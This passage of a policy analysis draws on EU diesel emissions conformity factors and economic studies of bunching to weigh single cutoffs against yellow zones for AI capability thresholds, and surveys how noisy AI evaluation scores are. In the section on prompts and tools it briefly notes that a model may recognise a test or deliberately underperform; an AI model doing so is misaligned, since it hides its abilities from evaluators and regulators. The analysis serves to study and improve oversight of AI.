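Critics instead compared the factor with the legal limit. The European Parliament's environment committee called it a blanket exemption from the Euro 6 limit and wanted a factor that covered only measurement error, in place by 2017. The full Parliament rejected the committee's objection in early 2016 by 323 votes to 317, with 61 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Emissions from light passenger and commercial vehicles (Euro 6)*. Greg Archer of the campaign group Transport & Environment, quoted in Air Quality News' *EU car emissions test proposals a disgraceful stitch up*,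 said the technology to solve the problem typically cost €100 per car. Anne Hidalgo, the mayor of Paris, called the factors "a licence to pollute", and C40, a network of large cities, repeated the phrase in *The General Court of the European Union upholds action brought by cities* (2018).

Parliament's inquiry agreed with the critics about the technology. Independent tests had found Euro 6 cars that emitted less than 1.5 times the limit on the road, including some that emitted much less than the limit itself. The inquiry concluded that some carmakers had, for economic reasons, chosen technology that met the limits only in the laboratory. These findings weaken the case for a transitional concession, although a few clean models do not prove that every carmaker could have redesigned its range within two years. They do not affect the case for a measurement margin, which is needed because measurements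 can be wrong even for a clean car.

### The court cases

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the EU's General Court to annul the factors, arguing that the Commission had no right to adopt road limits looser than the Euro 6 limit, which Parliament and the member states had set in 2007. The court agreed in December 2018. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the limit was an essential element of the 2007 law, so the Commission could not change it through technical rules, and that the law required cars to meet it in real driving. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. That reasoning is harder to apply to a small margin based only on instrument error.

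To avoid a legal gap, the court kept the factors in force until 12 months after the appeal deadline passed or an appeal failed. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In June 2019 the Commission also asked Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, to write the factors into law. Parliament wanted the factors to end on 30 September 2022, after which cars would be judged on the raw reading. The Council objected that portable instruments were still inaccurate and that dropping the factors without scientific evidence would be inappropriate. DieselNet reports that Parliament and the Council had still not agreed by April 2021.

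On appeal, the Commission argued that it had changed only the way authorities checked the limit, since cars still had to pass the laboratory test. Advocate General Bobek, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice, accepted in his opinion (*Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*, 2021) that the road test had probably improved matters in practice. But he thought the proper comparison was with the limit that carmakers should have been meeting already. By that standard the Commission had tolerated further breaches, so he advised the court to uphold the annulment.

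The Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case in January 2022 because they had no standing to bring it. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that a city can challenge such a rule only if the rule directly affects its legal position. The factors governed which new cars carmakers could sell and did not prevent a city from restricting traffic. The court therefore never decided whether the Commission had the power to set the factors, and the General Court's annulment never took effect.

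Bobek had warned that strict rules on standing can give regulators a reason to write technical rules that industry likes. Regulators often negotiate these rules with the industry concerned, which may then be the only party able to challenge them in court. The same problem could arise with an allowance for AI developers, because the people whom a miss would harm might have no way to contest the allowance.

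### Road emissions after the change

New diesel cars became much cleaner on the road. The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015, about a quarter of them approved before the road test became compulsory. Most of the older diesel cars far exceeded the limit, emitting up to several grams per kilometre. All roughly 90 newer cars, petrol and diesel, stayed within their road limits.

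Those limits included factors of 2.1 or 1.43, so newer cars could meet them while emitting more than 80 mg/km. Comparing older and newer cars also does not isolate the effect of the road test, because market surveillance and public attention increased after the scandal too. But DieselNet reports that carmakers had to improve their exhaust catalysts to pass, or add them to diesel models that had none, so the test probably caused much of the improvement.

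A lenient limit in a realistic test apparently reduced pollution more than a strict limit in an unrealistic one. This is only an analogy for AI, but if it holds, a regulator may gain more from better elicitation than from moving a cutoff by a few points.

### A cliff at a higher number

A conformity factor is a guard band that always favours the carmaker. It raises the limit but keeps a sharp cutoff between passing and failing. With a road limit of 120 mg/km, a car that measures 119 passes and one that measures 121 fails, just as cars at 79 and 81 would have under the original limit of 80.

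A larger allowance lets more polluting cars pass. Suppose the instrument has a standard error of 10 mg/km, so the margin of 0.24 is about two standard errors. The table shows what would happen to three diesel cars with different true emissions.

| Road limit | Car at 80 mg/km fails | Car at 100 mg/km passes | Car at 130 mg/km passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no margin) | 50% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 99 (margin of 0.24) | 3% | 46% | about 0.1% |
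| 114 (margin of 0.43) | under 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 120 (margin of 0.5) | under 0.1% | 98% | 16% |
| 168 (factor of 2.1) | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A margin of 0.24 protects nearly all cars that just comply. A larger margin prevents few more false alarms but adds many misses.

Carmakers also don't have to explain results that fall within the allowance, whereas a bank in the yellow zone has to explain its exceptions if it wants to avoid a higher capital requirement. A diesel car that measures 110 mg/km passes under the limit of 114 with no further inquiry, although its true emissions may well be over 80. The regulator could have asked for a second trip or a laboratory check of the instrument in such cases, which would have turned the allowance into a yellow zone.

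One part of the European system does come close to a middle zone, but only for models whose carmaker has chosen to declare a maximum road value below the Euro 6 limit. Authorities later check cars in use against that value plus the margin. If the carmaker declares 50 mg/km when the margin is 0.43, and cars in use are later measured at 90 mg/km, they meet the legal road limit of 114 but exceed the declared value plus margin, which is about 72. According to DieselNet, the carmaker must then take corrective action.

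### What the annual review changed

The yearly review lowered the margin and improved the instruments. In 2016 manufacturers of portable instruments supported halving the permitted zero drift, and the Commission made the stricter requirement law the following year. The margin fell from 0.5 to 0.43 before the final factor took effect, and then to 0.10 in 2023. For a diesel car, the planned allowance of 40 mg/km above the legal limit shrank to 8 mg/km. The transitional concession ended separately, on dates fixed in 2016.

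The law changed more slowly than the evidence. The Commission reduced the margin for nitrogen oxides only twice in seven years, although the regulation called for annual reviews. From the 2021 assessment until September 2023, the Joint Research Centre's estimate implied a road limit of 98 mg/km for diesel cars, while the law allowed 114 mg/km.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) bases the latest reduction on the Centre's assessments of 2020 and 2021, but its margin of 0.10 is well below the 0.23 the Centre estimated in 2021. The regulation also changed how testers calculate road test results, which may explain part of the difference. It replaced the term "conformity factor" with "error margin", which fits an allowance that no longer includes time to adapt. A United Nations regulation on road tests, published in the EU's Official Journal in January 2024,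 uses the same margin. Euro 7, which the EU adopted in 2024 to succeed Euro 6, keeps the limit for diesel cars at 80 mg/km.

The reviewers could make progress because they could check the portable instruments against laboratory equipment, using both at the same time to measure the exhaust of a car on rollers. In about 95% of such comparisons, the two measurements agreed to within 15% or 15 mg/km, whichever was larger. AI evaluators have no such reference for elicitation. An annual review of an AI margin could therefore reduce the part that covers random error, but there would be much less evidence for adjusting the part that covers weak elicitation.

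## How firms behave near cutoffs, and the case for a single line

If falling just short of an announced cutoff saves a lot of money, some firms will arrange to do so. Economists have measured this behaviour in tax and labour law, under rules with one cutoff and rules with many, so their findings help in choosing between a single cutoff and several smaller steps.

### How economists measure bunching

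A notch is a boundary at which a person's or firm's total cost jumps. Most income taxes avoid notches by applying each higher rate only to income above the boundary, so earning one more dollar never leaves anyone worse off. A single cutoff for AI obligations is a large notch. Bunching is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a boundary.

To measure bunching, economists divide the cases into narrow bands and count the cases in each. They fit a smooth curve to the bands far from the boundary and use it to estimate what the counts near the boundary would have been without the notch. Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms at every headcount around a limit of 50 employees, but the data contain 400 firms with 49 employees and none with 50, 51 or 52. The 300 extra firms probably came from the three empty bands, so the most affected firms would have had 52 employees and gave up three to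 stay under the limit.

The curve is the weak point of the method, because nobody observes what would have happened without the boundary. People also favour round numbers, so a cluster at an income of 500,000 may have nothing to do with tax. Bunching is harder to see when people cannot control their incomes exactly, because they end up scattered around the boundary. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study using South African tax records, warns that the usual methods may then underestimate people's responses and overstate the precision of the estimate.

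### Three studies of notches

The American Gas Guzzler Tax applies to new cars with poor fuel economy. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for one rated just below that. It then rises by $300 to $1,300 with each further mile per gallon lost, up to $7,700 for ratings below 12.5. Fuel economy labels create a milder notch because they round to whole numbers, so a car at 29.5 appears as 30 and one at 29.4 as 29.

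*Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) examined cars' fuel-economy ratings before rounding. Carmakers had adjusted the ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the lower tax or the better label. If they had ignored the boundaries, about as many ratings would have fallen just below them as just above. Raising a rating by a tenth of a mile per gallon saves $1,000 in tax per car at 22.4 but nothing at 22.0, although it saves about the same amount of fuel. The boundaries therefore concentrate engineering effort on cars that happen to be near them. The tax has eleven steps, so dividing a large jump into smaller ones does not by itself end bunching at the boundaries.

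The second study concerns a French labour law that required firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and without the law the number of firms would decline smoothly with size. They used the excess of firms just below 50 employees and the shortage of larger ones to estimate that the law's cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

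The estimated cost to the whole economy depends heavily on whether wages can fall. If they can, workers bear much of the cost through lower pay, and fewer lose their jobs. In an earlier version of their paper, based on data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at less than 1% of GDP if wages were flexible and more than 5% if they could not fall. The evidence for these costs is weaker than the evidence from the bulge that firms respond to the boundary.

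Pakistan's income tax had notches because each higher rate applied to a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earned 500,000 kept 450,000 after tax, while someone who earned 510,000 kept 446,250. Nobody should have chosen an income between 500,000 and about 514,000, because they would have kept more by earning exactly 500,000.

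Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found sharp bunching below such boundaries in Pakistani tax records and gaps above them, though many taxpayers remained in the gaps. In the published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, they used those taxpayers to estimate how many people fail to respond, for instance because they don't know the rule or can't adjust their income. If 60% of taxpayers fail to respond, the observed bunching comes from the other 40%, and full responsiveness would produce two and a half times as much. Kleven and Waseem found that most taxpayers in these ranges did not respond. They also concluded that people were only modestly sensitive to tax rates in general, and that the notches caused large responses because the jumps were so steep.

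AI developers probably resemble the carmakers more than the Pakistani taxpayers, because there are few of them, they employ experts, and they can test a model privately before the official test. So they may respond to a notch more fully than most taxpayers do, although none of the three studies involved a test as noisy as an AI evaluation.

Bunching also does not always harm the public. A carmaker that improves a car's fuel economy by a tenth of a mile per gallon to avoid the tax still saves fuel. Likewise, a developer that removes dangerous material from its training data to stay under a capability threshold makes its model somewhat safer. But a developer that gets the same score by weakening elicitation leaves the danger unchanged and hides it. A regulator who saw a cluster of scores at 49% could not tell from the scores alone which had happened.

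### Kolber's argument for gradual legal effects

The legal scholar Adam Kolber objects to cliffs on principle. In "Smooth and Bumpy Laws" (2014), he calls a legal relationship smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a small change can have a dramatic effect or none at all. Negligence law is bumpy because a driver who takes barely enough care owes nothing, while one who takes slightly less may owe the whole cost of a victim's injuries.

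Kolber argues that the reasons behind a law are often smooth even when the law is bumpy. If people deserve punishment in proportion to their blame, slightly more blame should bring slightly more punishment. A bumpy law therefore needs a justification, such as lower cost or clearer notice. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, agrees that the law is full of jumps in punishment, even though criminal law values proportionality.

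Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that scholars often argue about how to classify conduct without saying what consequences should follow. AI experts may likewise disagree about whether a threshold belongs at 45% or 55% because one group imagines a reporting duty and the other a ban on release. They might disagree less if they specified the consequences first.

His argument supports graduated duties only where danger itself increases gradually, and only for duties that a regulator can scale, such as monitoring.

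### The case for a single line

A single line is easy to check, because an official only has to compare one number with another. A zone needs two edges, interim duties, a retest, a rule for combining results and a default if the answer is still unclear. Developers can bargain over each of these, much as governments bargained over the margin in European car emissions tests.

A single line also leaves officials little discretion. An official who can choose between a retest and full obligations will face pressure from a company with a lucrative model to release, and may know less than the company's staff. Bank supervision has moved towards firmer rules for the yellow zone since 1996.

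Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards" (1992) explains when it is worth deciding the content of a law in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, specifies what is allowed before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are most useful when the same situation arises often.

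By that test, the case for a detailed rule on advanced AI models is mixed. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models (general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks) will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028. That is very few compared with the drivers on a road. But developers spend months and large sums on each model and need to know their likely duties before they begin, so advance notice is valuable even when there are few models.

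Kaplow's argument supports deciding in advance, which a regulator can do with several boundaries or with one. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, separates the choice between smooth and bumpy laws from the choice between rules and standards. For example, a fine that rises with every mile per hour over the limit is a smooth rule. A regulator could publish the edges of a yellow zone, the number of tasks in the retest and the duties at each stage, and leave officials no more discretion than under a single cutoff.

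A zone cannot easily match a line as a natural point of agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such obvious choices focal points and applied the idea to limits in war. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talks, but to settle on "some gas" they would have to agree on how much. A focal point is also hard to erode, because a party that crosses it slightly has no equally obvious place to stop.

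This argument is strongest for a complete ban, such as one on models that copy themselves to other computers without permission. It is weaker for a score of 50%, which stands out only because it is a round number. Round numbers don't guarantee agreement, since the European Union chose 10²⁵ training operations and California chose 10²⁶.

A single line is also hard to argue over only if the measurement is hard to argue over. A developer that scores 51% against a 50% threshold can still dispute the prompts, the scoring and the choice of tasks. A single line is therefore most attractive for quantities that both sides can measure almost exactly, and least attractive for noisy test scores.

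### One large step or three small ones

Suppose that full obligations cost a developer $90 million. One rule imposes them all at a score of 50%. A second rule imposes $30 million of duties at 44%, another $30 million at 50% and the last $30 million at 56%, creating a yellow zone with two levels of interim duties. The table shows how much the developer saves by lowering its score by two points.

| Change in score | Saving with one step | Saving with three steps |
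|---|---|---|
| 45% to 43% | 0 | $30 million |
| 48% to 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% to 49% | $90 million | $30 million |
| 54% to 52% | 0 | 0 |
| 57% to 55% | 0 | $30 million |
| Average for scores spread evenly from 40% to 60% | $9 million | $9 million |

The three steps cut the largest saving by two thirds, but three times as many models are close enough to a boundary to benefit, so the average saving is the same. Whether the steps reduce bunching depends on how much it costs to lower a model's score. If lowering it by two points costs $40 million, perhaps because the developer has to retrain the model, doing so pays only under the single cutoff. If it costs $10 million, it pays under both rules, and three times as many developers will do it under the three-step rule.

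The result changes again if the developer can choose how many points to take off its model's score, at $10 million per point. It would take off as many as nine points to avoid the obligations with one step, but at most three at any boundary with three steps. The share of models affected is the same, but a score that is nine points too low misleads the regulator far more than one that is three points too low. This is probably the best argument for smaller steps.

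Weak elicitation may cost almost nothing, and it can save money on testing. Smaller steps would then do little to discourage it and would give more developers a reason to try it. A regulator could discourage it by having outside testers repeat the evaluation with strong tools, but a yellow zone requires this retest only for scores within the zone, not below it. Developers would then be most tempted to score just below the lower edge, because lowering a score from 45% to 43% avoids the retest that might have exposed the weak elicitation. Random checks on green models would reduce this temptation.

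Random error makes bunching less profitable. On the test of 200 tasks with a cutoff of 50%, a model with a true rate of 51% triggers the obligations about 64% of the time, and one with a true rate of 49% triggers them about 42% of the time. With the single cutoff, lowering the true rate by those two points therefore saves about $20 million on average, instead of the $90 million it would save without random error. With the three steps, it saves about $10 million. A developer that wanted to be 95% sure of scoring below 50% would have to lower the true rate to about 44%. These figures assume that the developer cannot keep retrying the test until it passes.

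With hysteresis, obligations might begin at 56% and end only at 44%. To escape them, a developer already under them would have to hide a large part of its model's ability, which is harder than hiding two points. But developers also have more reason to avoid obligations that are difficult to leave, so bunching just below 56% may increase.

### Waiting in the yellow zone

A yellow zone also gives developers a reason to delay the retest. Suppose full obligations cost $90 million a year and interim duties $30 million. A developer whose model is probably over the threshold then saves $5 million for each month the retest takes. It might dispute the choice of tasks, deliver the model late or ask for another round of testing. If a newer model replaces the old one after six months, the developer has saved $30 million and may never face the full obligations for the old one.

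A deadline would remove most of this incentive if full obligations began automatically when it passed. The regulator would need an exception for delays that it or the outside testers cause, and developers would then argue over who was responsible. Interim duties that grow each month would avoid another sudden jump in obligations at the deadline but would make the rule more complicated.

None of the three studies covers a middle zone with a retest, so they can't show how common such waiting would be. The closest evidence is the tentative finding that banks already heading for the yellow zone then had more exceptions.

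### Bunching at AI compute thresholds

Laws already attach duties to training compute, and a developer can control compute much more precisely than a test score. If AI developers bunch anywhere, compute thresholds are a likely place. Kaplan worries that developers could game a different measure, pretraining loss.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Californian law. This could look like bunching. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises the explanation from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms. He also says that the threshold can miss capable models.

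The disclosure alone does not show that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Bunching means an excess of models just below a line, and Anthropic said only that most were below it. Some used considerably less compute. A model trained with a fifth of the permitted compute is poor evidence of an attempt to stay just under the limit. A company with more efficient algorithms would need less compute even without the law.

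The legal incentive is also weaker than it appears. A commenter on backslashN's note points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Under *California SB 53*, one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so keeping its other models below the line would avoid only the duties attached to those other models. Models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are also above the European line. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the American threshold for large developers fall to 10²⁵, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors.

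None of this rules out avoidance by Anthropic or anyone else. A proper test would need the compute used to train each model from many developers, including compute used in later stages of training. Researchers could then compare the number of models just below and just above each line, before and after the law took effect. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. The research group Epoch AI says that models with less compute are less likely to appear in its data, so some models just below a line may be missing from public records.

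Even complete records might not settle the matter soon, because there are so few models. If a smooth curve predicted five models in the band just below a line, chance alone would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. Researchers would need to find at least ten to reject chance as the explanation at the usual 5% significance level.

The incentive to bunch below the line also depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, followed by a closer evaluation to inform the choice of safeguards. A developer would then gain little by staying just under the line, unless it expected the evaluation to go badly.

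## How much AI capability scores vary

A yellow zone has to cover a test's random error, but if that error is large, almost every new model will fall in the zone. Evaluators published many measurements of this error in 2025 and 2026. Most of these measurements come from tests of ordinary skills, such as programming or reading images, so the error in tests of dangerous abilities may be larger or smaller.

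### The choice of tasks

The evaluation group METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR tests models mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

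Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The imprecision comes mainly from the choice of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions.

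Few of these tasks are close to any given length. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, counts 14 tasks that take between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. A success rate based on 14 independent tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the conventional yellow zone around a 50% cutoff would be 44 points wide. Adding tasks would reduce this random error, but long tasks are expensive because METR pays professionals to complete most of them first.

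Random and systematic error can be hard to tell apart. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public. The gap could come from memorised answers, which would be a systematic error, but METR suspects that a small number of tasks had a large influence. It suspects this because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and because most of the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, a type the model is generally good at.

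### Repeated runs

In a 2025 joint exercise, government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science studied how results vary across repeated runs. Teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia gave two unnamed open models ten attempts at each of 79 Intercode hacking tasks and 40 harder Cybench tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the Intercode tasks, and the other did so for 57%.

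A single run is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. The average over all tasks is steadier. Its uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which fits Miller's point that extra runs remove only the error caused by randomness in a model's answers. METR saw a similar pattern when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would give better estimates only for the last group.

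### Succeeding once or every time

A model's score also depends on how consistently it must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would give 16 correct answers for a family, four for each variant. The same five models averaged 86%.

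Much of this shortfall comes from models repeatedly failing the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading model, gave a wrong answer on 2.2% of single tries. If those errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers for only about 70% of the families. It did so for 92%, because it mostly failed on the same questions each time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it answered correctly only some of the time. Repeating the same questions would average out only the errors from these inconsistent answers.

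On the exam, the 12 best models' failures on questions from the same family had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. With four questions per family, this makes the standard error 13% to 26% larger than the simple formula gives.

Anyone setting a capability threshold has to specify which kind of success counts. If the cutoff were 80%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would exceed it on single tries (91%) but fall far below it on consistency (63%). A hacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success, so a test of hacking ability should probably give the model many attempts. Consistency matters more for an attack with many steps that must all work. The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong.

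### AI judges

When a task has no single correct answer, evaluators often have one AI model grade another's work. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how often such judges contradict themselves. The judges set the difficulty of 378 actions in a simulated crisis, and dice rolls then determined whether each action succeeded. When Epstein repeated the judging with the same dice rolls, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if the judge could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, compared with 14% to 16% if the judge chose the difficulty freely. Epstein has not yet shown that the grading of AI evaluations behaves the same way.

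Changes like these partly cancel out if they are equally likely in both directions. On a test of 200 tasks, changing 5% of the verdicts at random would typically move the score by about 1.6 points, and changing 15% would move it by about 2.7. In Epstein's study, a panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only eight.

Adding more tasks to a test does not remove a judge's bias. In another part of the 2025 joint exercise, two AI judges assessed whether AI agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one judge disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. If a judge were too lenient in 16% of cases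 and too strict in 8%, its score would be eight percentage points too high.

Evaluators can estimate this bias by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The bias is smaller when the judge has a reference answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the judge compared each response with a reference answer. A second AI model then reviewed the responses marked wrong and considered only 3% of them possibly correct or defensible.

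### Prompts, tools and computing budget

Weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt or too little compute, causes a systematic error that varies greatly between models. When Kelly and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to high, Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score rose from 35% to 68%, while GPT-6 Astra's rose by only 2.5 points. A regulator therefore could not correct for limited compute by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

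More computing power does not always raise a model's score. In the joint hacking exercise, the teams limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One model reached that limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit produced almost no more successes, because the model kept repeating approaches that had already failed. UK AISI warns that a low limit could still understate what stronger models can do.

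The other changes in that exercise had modest effects. Changing the prompt made no significant difference overall, though one prompt lowered a model's Intercode score from 57% to 51%. Without their Python tool, the models usually found another way to run the same code, but one used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and the other used 120 times as many. With a tight token limit, losing the tool might have mattered much more. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

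Some systematic errors come from how the model responds to being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools partly to make tests harder to recognise. A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case repeating the test would probably reproduce the low score.

### The same test in three laboratories

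The clearest comparison between laboratories comes from late 2024, when institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows some of their scores, as reported in Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
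| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the teams had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. They found this by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. Correcting these differences reduced the largest gap from 6.5 points to 1.6. Repeating the Singaporean test unchanged would have produced the same low score.

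The gap in reading comprehension came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a mistake. The American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, although each has a margin of error of less than half a point. A yellow zone based on those margins would be only a point or two wide. With a cutoff of 78%, the same model would be red in the American test, green in the British one and probably yellow in the Singaporean one.

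The American score is probably the most informative for a capability threshold because it comes from the strongest elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's guide for outside evaluators, recommends using the same scoring rules for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to learn what each model can do. The guide also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model by fitting their methods too closely to a test. One safeguard is to choose the prompt using a separate set of tasks, as METR does.

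The 2025 exercise does not provide a newer comparison of this kind, because each institute deliberately varied different settings.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR is running into this problem, and announced in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than about 30 hours. Rerunning the tasks does not help, because too few of them are hard enough to show where a strong model begins to fail.

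For models near the top of the range, METR's estimates depend more on how it analyses the data. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. It would also raise their 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which they are predicted to succeed 80% of the time, by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

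The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are therefore often ones whose length METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look more capable than they are. Correcting for this might lower their 50% time horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Running the models more times will not remove this bias, because it comes from random error in the human times.

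A regulator should retire a test well before models approach its ceiling. For a threshold on the 50% time horizon, the test needs plenty of tasks both longer and shorter than the threshold, with human completion times that several people have confirmed.

### Zone width and the pace of progress

The conventional yellow zone is as wide as a 90% confidence interval. A 95% interval is about a fifth wider, so it must be scaled down. The table converts some published intervals into zone widths and compares them with the progress from one model to the next. Time horizons grow multiplicatively, so the table gives their widths as factors.

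| Measure | Published interval | Implied zone width | Progress between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5 | 159.3 to 165.8 (90%) | 6.4 points | 2.2 points on average between record-holders |
| METR time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min (95%) | factor of 7.6 | factor of 2.5 from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 |
| METR time horizon, typical model | factor of 2 either side (95%) | factor of 3.2 | as above |
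| *Humanity's First Exam*, consistency of Claude Fable 5.2 | 66% to 81% (95%) | 12 points | 24 points from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 |

Epoch AI calculates its index from many benchmarks, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, in 12 steps. If models advance in equal steps, the average number that land in a zone is the zone's width divided by the step size. On Epoch's index, that average is about three successive record-holders.

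For example, a cutoff of 158 with a six-point zone would make every score from 155 to 161 yellow. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, all record-holders released between December 2025 and March 2026, would have been yellow. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7 and would have been the first red model. By mid-August, at least 13 other models from eight developers would also have been yellow, mostly because they were catching up with the earlier leaders.

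The width of a zone can also be expressed in months of progress. Epoch finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year, so a 6.4-point zone covers five and a half months. For time horizons, a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives METR's most recent estimate of the doubling time as 4.3 months. At that rate, the typical zone covers about seven months, and the zone for Claude Opus 4.5 covers more than a year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is well inside the interval for Opus 4.5, although METR used a larger set of tasks for the newer model.

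Other models' scores would skip the zone entirely. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the consistency score rose from 50% to 74%, an increase twice the width of the zone. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another LessWrong post, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 87 hours, about seven times that of Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That increase would be more than enough to skip the typical zone. But the post derives this estimate from scores on Epoch's index, and METR's tasks are too short to check it.

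When a score jumps from below the zone to far above it, the regulator can still clearly classify the model as red. But nobody gets a warning, so the developer may not have safeguards ready when it needs them. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring tests of partly trained versions, which would make the steps between measurements smaller.

If progress is slow relative to the width of the yellow zone, yellow could become the usual status for leading developers. A new record-holder appeared on Epoch's index about every 53 days on average. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so a retest could often finish before the next record-holder arrived, but the new model might well be yellow too. Leading developers might then spend months under interim duties, which would have to provide real protection without being too burdensome to sustain for that long.

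More data would narrow the zone. The 90% interval for GPT-5.2 was 8.0 points wide in an earlier table from Epoch AI and 3.4 points wide in the September 2026 data, presumably because Epoch had results from more benchmarks. The model's score rose by 1.3 points, and it went from two points behind Gemini 3 Pro to slightly ahead. But a regulator has to decide around the time of release, when it has the least data.

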